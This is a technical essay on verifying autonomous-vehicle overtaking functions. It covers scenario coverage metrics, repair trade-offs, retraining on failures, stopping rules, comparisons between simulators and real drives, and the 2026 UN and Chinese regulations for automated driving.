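de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, argue that concrete scenarios are a poor basis for a coverage percentage because there are practically infinitely many of them. They count categories of scenarios and descriptive tags instead. For every pair of category and tag, they count the matching scenarios up to a required number n, add up the counts and divide by the highest possible total.

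Suppose the categories are completed and aborted overtakes, the tags are "rain" and "lorry ahead", and n is 10. If the four pairs have 40, 12, 10 and 3 scenarios, they count as 10, 10, 10 and 3, and the coverage is 33/40, or about 83%. Only the pair with 3 scenarios falls short of n.

de Gelder and colleagues applied this measure to highD, the dataset of motorway recordings. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. With n = 10 and 18 tags, coverage was 100%. A different measure asks what share of all moments in the recordings belongs to any scenario, and it came to only about 75%. In the remaining moments, there was either no other vehicle nearby or none that fitted a category. Adding the category "no leading vehicle" would raise this measure to 100% as well.

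This comparison with recorded traffic can reveal situations missing from the engineers' description, which measuring the volume of a scenario space cannot do. But a category as broad as "no leading vehicle" covers such situations without adding much information. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) also lists coverage of requirements, which misses any situation for which nobody wrote a requirement, such as overtaking an over-wide vehicle.

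### Two repairs and what they cost

With its original threshold of 350 m, the function in the worked example fails in 4.3% of the space, overtakes safely in 60.0% and stays behind in the rest.

The first repair, which forbids overtaking at speed differences under 8 m/s, leaves failures in 0.11% of the space. A second round of 1,000 random runs will probably find some of them. Permitted overtakes now need at most 412.5 m, so the developers raise the threshold from 350 to 420 m, and no failures remain in the model.

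The first rule also forbids about 25% of the overtakes that were safe before, and the second forbids about 11% more. Per unit of volume, the first gives up 3.6 safe overtakes for every failure it prevents, and the second gives up about 61. Other repairs would also have removed every failure, at very different costs:

| Version of the function | Fails | Overtakes safely |
|---|---|---|
| Original, threshold of 350 m | 4.3% | 60.0% |
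| Speed difference of at least 8 m/s | 0.11% | 44.9% |
| The same, with a threshold of 420 m | 0% | 38.0% |
| Threshold of 350 m, lead speed up to 15.5 m/s | 0% | 35.4% |
| Threshold of 660 m, no speed rule | 0% | 20.0% |
| Distance calculated from both speeds | 0% | 69.6% |

All percentages are shares of the whole scenario space. The last row shows the guard rule from the previous section without its safety margins. This version permits more safe overtakes than the original function because it addresses the cause of the failures and not just the region where they occur.

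Each round should therefore report completed overtakes as well as failures. In *Safe-by-Construction Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking using Control Barrier Functions and Model Predictive Control*, a 2023 study of overtaking with oncoming traffic, the controller completed 29 of 30 overtakes in one set of simulations, 11 in another and none in a third. It could keep a safe distance even when it did not overtake, so a count of collisions alone would not distinguish these results.

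Engineers can also shrink the uncovered region by making the scenario space smaller. If they remove lead speeds above 17 m/s from the worked example, the original function's failure share drops from 4.3% to 0.16% without any change to the software. This is legitimate only if the car never overtakes vehicles above that speed on the road, which again requires a guard rule.

### Refining the boundary of a stunt manoeuvre

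No published study appears to run the whole cycle on overtaking against oncoming traffic. Pagojus and colleagues traced the causes of their planner's 12 failures, which is the first half of a cycle. Malayjerdi and colleagues reported 92.2% safety for their abortable manoeuvre and left reaching 100% to further study. The studies that do iterate concern other manoeuvres, and each covers only part of the cycle.

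*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, from November 2026, refines the boundary between passing and failing runs. The manoeuvre is a J-turn, in which a car driving in reverse spins 180° and continues forwards. The researchers varied six parameters, including the weather and the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer, and simulated each of the 1,152 combinations once. They then replayed a search on the stored results to see how many runs it would have needed.

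The search starts at the corners of the space. When two runs differ in one parameter and only one passes, it tests the point halfway between them, repeating this until the passing and failing points are neighbours on the grid. It also tests the middle of the space. Finally, it tests the neighbours of passing points until no passing point has an untested neighbour.

The search took 631 runs, or 55% of the grid, and 411 of them were in the last step. It found 181 of the 195 passing points and 92.8% of the boundary. The 14 points it missed were in two small, isolated groups. Every value of every parameter appeared in at least one run, so coverage by that measure was 100%, although 521 combinations were still untested.

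The J-turn controller fails in most of the space, so the missed islands are safe, and missing them only leaves some usable conditions unidentified. An overtaking function should pass in most of its space, so a missed island there would be a group of collisions.

In the worked example, with an oncoming vehicle at 30 m/s and a distance of 350 m, the original function passes the test at a lead speed of 15 m/s and fails at 17.5 m/s. Three more runs, at 16.25, 15.63 and 15.31 m/s, narrow the boundary to between 15.31 and 15.63 m/s. With the first guard rule, the function also passes the test at 17.5 m/s, because it stays behind the lead vehicle. Since the runs at 15 and 17.5 m/s now both pass, the search doesn't test the speeds between them, where the remaining failures are.

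The researchers did not change the controller between steps, so their search shrinks the untested and undecided parts of the space but not the failing part.

### Retraining on the failures found

Developers of a learned driving function can train it on the failures instead of writing a rule. *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure, 2022) describes an early use of this approach for adaptive cruise control, which follows the vehicle ahead at a suitable distance. A neural network learned the task by reinforcement learning in a simulator with only two vehicles and no steering.

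After each period of training, a test method chose 8,192 scenarios, each defined by the two starting speeds, the gap and the lead vehicle's target speed, and the researchers stored them all in a library. In the next period, half of the training episodes started from random scenarios and half from library scenarios, with a preference for those from recent tests. The researchers repeated this for three generations and compared five test methods. The number of collisions in uniformly drawn scenarios fell with each generation.

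The final networks then drove through 1,000 new risky scenarios, in which the time to collision was below 5 seconds:

| How the training scenarios were chosen | Collisions in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Grid | 328 |
| Random sampling | 182 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 137 |
| Cross-entropy search | 105 |
| Adaptive multilevel splitting | 27 |

Adaptive multilevel splitting discards the least critical scenarios step by step, working towards shorter times to collision. The three guided methods also supplied the 1,000 test scenarios, which may have favoured the networks trained with them. Even so, the large differences suggest that retraining depends heavily on which failures the tests find.

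Retraining reduced the failing region, but the best network still collided in 27 runs. The Intelligent Driver Model, a simple car-following formula with few parameters, had no collisions in the same scenarios, although its average time to collision was shorter than that of the networks.

More recent systems sort the failures before retraining. In *DriveFoundry* (2026), a missing behaviour leads to new training examples, but if the system ranks possible manoeuvres wrongly, people review how it judged the consequences. Tests of the updated model on related cases then supply the next set of failures.

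### When to stop

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the redesign is probably finished when the weak region stops shrinking, but this may only mean that the developers have run out of effective repairs. Another rule is to stop after a set number of runs without a new failure. For the function that fails in 0.11% of the space, 200 random runs contain no failure about 80% of the time, so stopping after 200 such runs would usually end the work one repair too early.

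Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose a stricter rule for generative simulators, in which a learned model produces the traffic and reacts to the ego vehicle. Such simulators can produce failures that reveal nothing about the driving function, for example an emergency stop where the map has a broken connection. Of 1,219 events from one generative simulator, the researchers classed 690 as such artefacts. Their rule therefore counts only valid runs. Testing may stop when, over a recent window of runs,

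- coverage has almost stopped growing,
- hardly any new kinds of failure have appeared, and
- the uncertainty interval for the failure probability is narrow enough.

The share of artefacts must also stay below a limit, and no required category may be empty. The testers set all these limits themselves.

Cui and colleagues demonstrated the rule on a pool of runs they had built to resemble the output of such a simulator. They chose runs by a score that rewards new coverage, risk and realism and penalises repetition and artefacts. Testing stopped after 66 runs, none of them invalid. Choosing runs for coverage alone achieved higher coverage but took 109 runs and included invalid evidence.

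The score penalised runs already labelled as artefacts, so they were easy to avoid. The demonstration also checked coverage, kinds of failure and artefacts, but apparently not the width of the uncertainty interval. That condition matters a lot because even 66 random runs without a failure would only put the failure probability below about 4.5% by the 3/n rule. Runs chosen for their risk need a correction before they can be used to estimate a failure rate.

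The rule also depends on what counts as a new kind of failure. The labels matched in only 41% of the 141 runs checked, mainly because of disagreements about duplicates. The researchers say their results do not establish a universal number of runs or show that a function is safe enough.

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine experts from nine companies in six countries. None reported an established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient. The experts combine requirements and measurements with engineering experience, and time and budget also limit how much they test.

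### Tuning to the tests

If engineers rerun only the same scenarios, the number of failures can fall to zero while the function still fails in scenarios between them. A learned function can improve on the known failures without improving on similar ones, so engineers need to test it on new random scenarios after each change, just as they do for a new guard rule. Once they have used the failures in those scenarios to repair the function, the scenarios no longer count as new and become part of the regression tests, the old cases that engineers rerun after every change.

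*Driving Beyond Privilege*, a 2025 study of learned driving, trains overtaking policies on one set of routes and also tests them on a separate set they have never seen. The lead vehicle behaves the same way on both sets and there is no other traffic, so the new routes test how the policies handle unfamiliar roads, but not how they respond to unfamiliar behaviour by other drivers.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence from fresh samples, as they weaken QuantiVA's guarantees. If the developers stop as soon as 1,000 fresh runs contain no failure, a function that fails in 0.3% of the space has only a 5% chance of passing each test. But if it is tested after each of ten repairs that do not improve it, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once. The developers can keep one large sample for a single final test instead of making each test stricter.

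### New failures caused by a repair

A repair can break something that worked before. Suppose the repaired software applies the minimum speed difference of 8 m/s throughout the overtake rather than only before pulling out. If the lead vehicle then speeds up from 16.9 to 17.1 m/s while the ego is beside it, the function aborts an overtake that it could have completed. This would not show up in the worked example, because its lead vehicles never change speed.

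Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, measured such losses for two learned planners. They updated each planner on seven groups of recorded traffic situations, one group after another, and compared the result with the version they had started from. The tests were 56 simulated scenarios, none specifically about overtaking. In the updates shown here, the researchers trained only small added modules, either with or without replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier groups into the training:

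| Planner | Update | Passed before | Newly failed | Newly passed | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | without replay | 32 | 12 | 4 | 24 |
| PlanTF | with replay | 32 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Diffusion Planner | without replay | 48 | 28 | 2 | 22 |
| Diffusion Planner | with replay | 48 | 1 | 2 | 49 |

Retraining all of PlanTF's weights was even worse, as the planner newly failed 19 scenarios and newly passed 4. Replay helped, but no update method measurably improved on the original planner in simulated driving.

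Measuring only prediction accuracy could hide these losses. The updated PlanTF predicted recorded driving more accurately than the original in half of its 12 main runs, yet drove worse in simulation in all 12. The training data were recordings of good driving, not failures found by a search, so retraining on failures might have a different effect. These findings still show why developers should compare each new version with the one in service, scenario by scenario, and count gains and losses separately.

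Rerunning one old failure is a weak regression test, because a repair may fix that exact scenario and little else. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) therefore turns a failure into a family of variations that share its root cause and leaves out variations that fail for unrelated reasons. After an update, engineers can rerun the family to see whether the original fault persists, has weakened or has disappeared. For the worked example, such a family would combine small speed differences with many distances and oncoming speeds.

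### Parameters that nobody included

After both repairs, the function does not fail in a model where the ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s from the start. If the ego vehicle instead matches the lead vehicle's speed while following and accelerates at 2.4 m/s² as it pulls out, the function fails in about 0.17% of the space, more than the 0.11% that the second repair removed. For example, with a lead vehicle at 17 m/s and an oncoming vehicle at 30 m/s, the overtake needs 491 m instead of 412.5 m, and the ego vehicle collides at every distance from 420 m up to 491 m.

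Measurement errors have a similar effect. If the ego vehicle measures the lead vehicle's speed as 17 m/s when it is actually 17.5 m/s, it may overtake with 420 m available. But if an oncoming vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, the ego vehicle needs 440 m, even without counting the time it takes to accelerate.

The J-turn study found a much larger effect. Its controller's reported success rate of 90.11% was measured on dry asphalt from a single starting condition. The controller completed the turn within the same tolerance in only 18.7% of the 1,152 simulations, and in 16.9% it also met a new requirement that the car be stable at the end. No run passed when the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, probably because the suspension was still settling.

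Road conditions explain only part of the drop. The researchers also varied two of the controller's own settings, and half of the 12 combinations never succeeded. The best combination passed 56.2% of its runs, still far below 90%.

Engineers cannot detect a missing parameter from the coverage percentage, because neither the covered volume nor the total volume includes it. Adding the parameter can therefore lower the covered share from one iteration to the next, even though the engineers now know more. They should report the covered shares of the old space and the larger space separately.

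### Volume and exposure

Volume doesn't measure how often situations occur, so a small failure region can matter a great deal. After the first repair in the worked example, the remaining failures have lead speeds between 15.6 and 17 m/s. If half of all lead vehicles are lorries driving at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) and everything else is still uniformly distributed, failures occur in about 0.76% of situations, nearly seven times their 0.11% share of the volume. On a road without such lorries, the same region might hardly matter.

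Engineers can weight each part of the scenario space by its exposure, which is how often the car encounters it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes how to use exposure to convert the number of hazardous events observed in test scenarios into the number expected in natural traffic. Engineers can then first repair the regions that contribute most to this expected number, even if those regions are small.

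Without recorded overtakes to supply these weights, engineers can calculate the result for several plausible traffic mixes and report the range. They should also recalculate it after each repair, because a function that overtakes less often after a repair spends more time behind slow vehicles and meets a different mix of situations.

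## Do simulated results hold in other simulators and on the road?

A driving function that no longer fails in a simulator can still fail on the road, because the simulator may model the car or other drivers incorrectly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that checking the simulator against reality is as hard as validating the driving function itself.

Suppose developers know a function's accident probability both in the simulator and on the road, and the two differ by less than the permitted error of one in a billion. They then change the function. With a probability of one in 100 million, the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator doesn't model this confusion, because the old version never provoked it. Its estimate for the new version is wrong by ten times the permitted error, although the check of the old version was correct.

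The same can happen with the overtaking function in the worked example. The original version never pulls out with less than 350 m available, but the version that calculates the distance from both speeds pulls out with as little as 160 m if the lead and oncoming vehicles are slow. Road tests of the original version therefore don't record how oncoming drivers react to a car pulling out 160 m ahead. Some would brake, others would keep their speed and a few might swerve. Each round of verification ends with a changed function, so this problem recurs.

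The argument shows that checking the simulator with one function guarantees nothing about the next, but not that engineers have to repeat the whole check. The car's acceleration, brakes and sensor range stay the same when only the decision software changes, so engineers can concentrate on how other drivers react. The simulator also needs a precision of one in a billion only if it has to estimate the risk of very rare accidents. Engineers who use it to look for failures can examine each one they find.

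### Validating a simulator for one stated use

A more modest aim is to show that a simulator is accurate enough for one purpose. In the worked example, that purpose might be predicting how much distance an overtake needs on a dry, level road.

Take the variant in which the ego vehicle accelerates from the lead vehicle's speed to 25 m/s as it pulls out. If Δ is the difference between 25 m/s and the lead speed, and a is the acceleration, gaining 60 m takes

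60/Δ + Δ/(2a) seconds.

The simulated car accelerates at 2.4 m/s², but the real one, with four passengers, accelerates at only 2.0 m/s². With a lead speed of 15 m/s and an oncoming speed of 25 m/s, the simulated overtake needs 383 m and the real one 400 m. At a lead speed of 20 m/s, the error falls from 17 m to 9 m because the car accelerates less.

Over the speeds in the worked example, this error never exceeds 25 m. If it is the only error, engineers can trust a simulated overtake that passes with 40 m to spare, but one that passes with 10 m to spare could pass or fail on the road. QuantiVA applies the same reasoning to the error between its surrogate model and the simulator. Engineers need separate evidence for wet roads and for drivers who react to the ego vehicle, because the 25 m limit doesn't account for either.

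### Counting only failures that three simulators share

Real drives are expensive, so some researchers compare simulators with each other instead. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) compares BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey on lane keeping, using three neural networks that steer a car along a winding two-lane road. BeamNG models a car body that can deform, while the other two simulators treat the car as rigid. A run failed if the centre of the car strayed more than 2.2 m from the centre of its lane.

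The researchers' method, MultiSim, runs every road in two simulators during the search and favours roads on which the car fails in both. They then ran a selection of the failures five times in the third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if the car failed all five times. For comparison, they searched in one simulator and confirmed the failures in the other two. They also tested an older method that searches in two simulators separately and then exchanges the results.

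On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for the older method and 47% for searches in a single simulator. So more than half of the failures found in one simulator were not confirmed in the others. The 47% may be slightly too low, because single-simulator failures had to recur in ten runs (five in each of two simulators), while MultiSim's had to recur in only five.

The average also covers large differences between pairs of simulators. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for one network and 98% for another, but only about a quarter were valid for the third. The best pair for that network was BeamNG and Udacity, with 80% valid. Engineers with a new driving function would not know in advance which pair to choose.

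A search can produce a higher share of valid failures without finding more of them. For the first network, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair did, along with many more invalid ones. All the searches together took about 1,395 hours of computing, while confirming more than 6,000 failing tests took a little over 25 hours. Developers who have searched in only one simulator can therefore check their failures in a second one with little extra computing time.

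### Why a disputed failure may be real

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco assume that a failure in all three simulators reveals a genuine defect in the driving software. This is plausible, though three simulators can have the same inaccuracy. A failure that appears in only one simulator may also be real.

The researchers noticed that the car in Udacity could not steer as sharply as the cars in the other two simulators, and they suspect that this caused many of the failures that occurred only in Udacity. If the real car has a similar steering limit, those failures are the relevant ones.

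Requiring five failures out of five also removes some real failures. If a car leaves its lane in nine out of ten runs on a certain road, the chance that it does so five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so this test would reject the failure 41% of the time.

To save computing time, the researchers trained a random forest to predict which roads two simulators would disagree on, and skipped those roads. The average number of valid failures per search rose from 23.0 to 25.3 for the first network, from 15.5 to 15.8 for the second and from 4.1 to 8.3 for the third. However, most of the skipped roads lay between those where the car passed and those where it failed.

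Results from different simulators are likely to differ near the boundary between safe and failed overtakes, where engineers most need accurate results. Suppose the overtaking car accelerates at 2.4 m/s² in one simulator and 2.0 m/s² in another. With a lead speed of 15 m/s and an oncoming speed of 25 m/s, the overtake succeeds in the first and fails in the second when the oncoming vehicle is between 383 and 400 m away. If the engineers discard the runs with conflicting results, all the remaining failures are below 383 m, and they might set the function's threshold for overtaking at 385 m. A real car that accelerates at 2.0 m/s² would then start to overtake with the oncoming vehicle 390 m away, and collide.

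It is safer to treat such runs as part of the uncovered region until a better simulator or a real drive gives a clear result. Failures that occur in all simulators are still the best to repair first, since they are the least likely to waste the developers' time.

### SimFusion: when a fast simulator is good enough

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (November 2026) compared simulators of different fidelity in *SimFusion*. A high-fidelity simulator computes detailed physics and, in some cases, realistic sensor data. A low-fidelity simulator moves the vehicles by simple formulas and gives the driving software the exact position of every object. In this study, the low-fidelity simulators were 1.8 to 4 times faster.

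The researchers tested two driving programs. Autoware Mini had to brake for a crossing pedestrian and cope with a car cutting in. FrenetiX, a motion planner, had to change lanes on a highway among two to four other vehicles. The lane change is the closest to an overtake, but it involved no oncoming traffic. A run also failed if the car ended more than 2 m from its goal, so some of these failures may be harmless.

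In 592 scenarios run in both kinds of simulator, the results agreed in 78.5% of cases for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. In nearly all of these cases, the run passed in both simulators. Runs failed in both in only 1.7% of scenarios.

Overall agreement is as misleading here as overall accuracy was for surrogate models. The study's breakdown of error rates does not quite match its text, but under any interpretation the simple simulators detected at most about a quarter of the failures that occurred in the detailed ones. Based on these rates, a program that reported a pass for every scenario would have agreed with the detailed simulators more often than the simple simulators did.

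SimFusion, the researchers' method, predicts from a scenario's parameters whether the two simulators will agree. If the predicted probability of agreement is above 80%, it uses the simple simulator, and otherwise the detailed one. Disputed scenarios therefore get a closer look, whereas MultiSim's predictor throws them out. A search algorithm chooses the scenarios. The researchers compared SimFusion with searches in one simulator and with a surrogate model that replaces the detailed simulator when its prediction is clear enough. Each search had a fixed time budget, and only failures confirmed in the detailed simulator counted:

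| Scenario | Time budget | Simple only | Detailed only | With surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 3 h | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Another car cuts in | 2.5 h | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Ego changes lanes | 6 h | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion found the most failures in every scenario and ran the detailed simulator 31% less often than searches that used only that simulator. These numbers are averages over six searches.

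SimFusion's learned prediction outperformed a random choice between the simulators by only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. A random choice would thus have found about 36 failures in the lane-change scenario, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from mixing the simulators, although the researchers credit the learned prediction.

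Learning the prediction also requires paired runs, which took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini. If developers use the prediction for six searches, including this time raises the average time to find a failure in the pedestrian scenario from 44 to 62 seconds. If they search only once, the average is about 150 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds with the detailed simulator alone. So the method saves time only if developers can reuse the prediction, and they may have to collect new pairs after each repair to the driving function, because the old pairs show how it behaved before the repair.

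A pass in the simple simulator remains weak evidence. The researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed there and that SimFusion had not sent to the detailed simulator. When they ran these in the detailed simulator, 20% of the sampled pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the sampled lane-change scenarios failed. SimFusion finds failures quickly, but its passes should not count towards the covered part of the scenario space. The researchers also did not compare the detailed simulators with real drives.

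### Sixty-three trials with a real car

Comparing simulators cannot reveal a mistake they all share, so engineers also have to test in a real car. Wang, Amini and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation*, trained a neural network to overtake in a simulator and then put it in a real car without further training.

Their simulator builds its scenes from camera images recorded over about an hour and a half of real driving. It shifts the images to show the view from a slightly different position and adds other cars. The network learned through reinforcement learning to steer past the car in front, but it did not control the speed.

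The researchers then made 63 trials on a test track, about two hours of automated driving, at roughly 15 km/h. A safety driver intervened three times:

| Real trials | Number | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Front car stationary | 33 | 0 |
| Front car moving | 30 | 3 |
| Passing on the left | 32 | 0 |
| Passing on the right | 31 | 3 |

The first two rows and the last two divide the same 63 trials in different ways. All three interventions therefore happened while passing a moving car on the right. In one, the network steered back too early. The other car had left the camera's view, and the network apparently no longer responded to it. The researchers suspect that the camera had also turned slightly since they calibrated it. A turn of one degree shifts the apparent position of an object 5 m ahead by about 9 cm.

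In simulation, the network needed an intervention in 12.9% of 1,000 overtakes in a garage and 16.7% of 1,000 on rural roads. The similar rate of 10% for moving cars on the test track is weak evidence that the simulator predicts real failures, because it comes from only 3 interventions in 30 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 27%. An intervention also meant that the cars touched in the simulator, but that the safety driver took over on the track. The real trials began from harder starting positions as well.

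The average smallest gap between the cars also differed, at 0.2 to 0.25 m in simulation and more than 1 m on the track. The trials show that a network trained in simulation can steer a real car past another one at low speed, but neither they nor the few runs of the automated shuttle described earlier show how well it would do at 90 km/h or with an oncoming car.

Even if all 30 trials with a moving car had succeeded, the 3/n rule would only have bounded the failure probability below about 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 300 trials without a failure, or nearly ten hours at the researchers' pace.

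### Getting more out of a few real drives

Engineers learn more from an expensive road test if they simulate the same overtake and compare the measurements than if they only record a pass or fail.

Testers can check the simulated acceleration in the worked example without an oncoming car by timing an overtake of a car driving at 15 m/s on an otherwise empty test track. If the manoeuvre takes 8.5 s instead of the simulated 8.1 s, the simulator underestimates the required distance to an oncoming vehicle travelling at 25 m/s by 17 m. Timing one such drive is a better test of the simulator than observing that an overtake ended without a collision.

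A series of these comparisons can also support a guarantee of the kind used for surrogate models. Suppose the engineers choose 59 overtakes at random from the scenario space, then drive and simulate each one. They can then say with 95% confidence that, in at least 95% of that space, the simulator's error is no larger than the largest error they observed. If they instead choose overtakes on which simulators disagree, they settle the most doubtful cases but can no longer draw this conclusion.

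Tests on an empty track can't show how oncoming drivers react. Engineers can study that in recorded traffic or with people in a driving simulator. Until they know more, they can have the simulated oncoming driver keep going without braking. This makes the test stricter in most cases, though not if real drivers sometimes swerve into the ego vehicle's path.

### What authorities accept

Regulators have begun to accept simulation as part of the evidence, provided makers show why it is credible. There was no international standard for showing this until ISO/PAS 34506:2026 in November 2026. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the standard assesses a simulator at three levels: how well it performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. The third level matches the idea of validating a simulator for a stated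 use. A good simulator can still fail at this level if testers use it for something it was not built for, such as testing a camera in rain when the simulator has no model of rain.

The standard supports two sets of United Nations rules for automated driving systems but does not replace them. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted both in June 2026. One is a global technical regulation, and the other, Regulation No. 185, governs the official approval of new vehicle types. Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object to it, and it fails if more than a fifth do.

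According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and to test in simulation, on tracks and on roads. They must also present a safety case, which is a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitor vehicles after sale. An amendment from June 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require them to document the coverage and limits of each simulation toolchain. The amendment also states that the detailed rules for confirmatory track tests apply when such a test takes place or is required, which suggests that not every approval needs one.

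The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft relied on this kind of safety assurance rather than explicit performance figures. A manufacturer whose car overtakes would therefore have to choose its own pass criterion, such as 1.5 s to spare, and defend it in the safety case. This leaves room for good engineering but makes it hard to compare failure rates between manufacturers. The motoring federation FIA warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating the rules as definitive validation of the technology.

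China's mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 is more specific. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers systems that drive by themselves but may ask the driver to take over (Level 3), as well as systems that do not depend on a driver within their operating conditions (Level 4). A system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. Beijing Youth Daily's *自动驾驶系统研发验证过程中须开展道路试验* (2026) describes three parts of the assessment:

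- an audit of the maker's ability to ensure safety
- a check of the product's safety file
- confirmatory tests by independent laboratories in simulation, on tracks and on roads

The Chinese standard also sets out a uniform system of test scenarios, which makes results from different makers easier to compare. Neither the newspaper's account nor GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the UN rules contains a specific requirement for overtaking or lane changes. But if a system overtakes, the UN safety case has to cover that manoeuvre, because makers must show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task.

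The UN is still discussing whether simulation may replace some physical tests altogether. GlobalAutoRegs's list of open questions includes how to grade a simulator's credibility and how large the safety margins should be to allow for its errors. In the worked example, the question about margins is whether a simulated overtake with 10 m to spare should pass when the simulator may be wrong by 25 m.

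Ten confirmatory drives are too few to establish a failure rate, but they are enough to reveal that a simulated car always accelerates too quickly. Laboratories would therefore learn more by asking the maker to predict the result of each drive in advance, including the distance left at the end, and comparing the predictions with their measurements.
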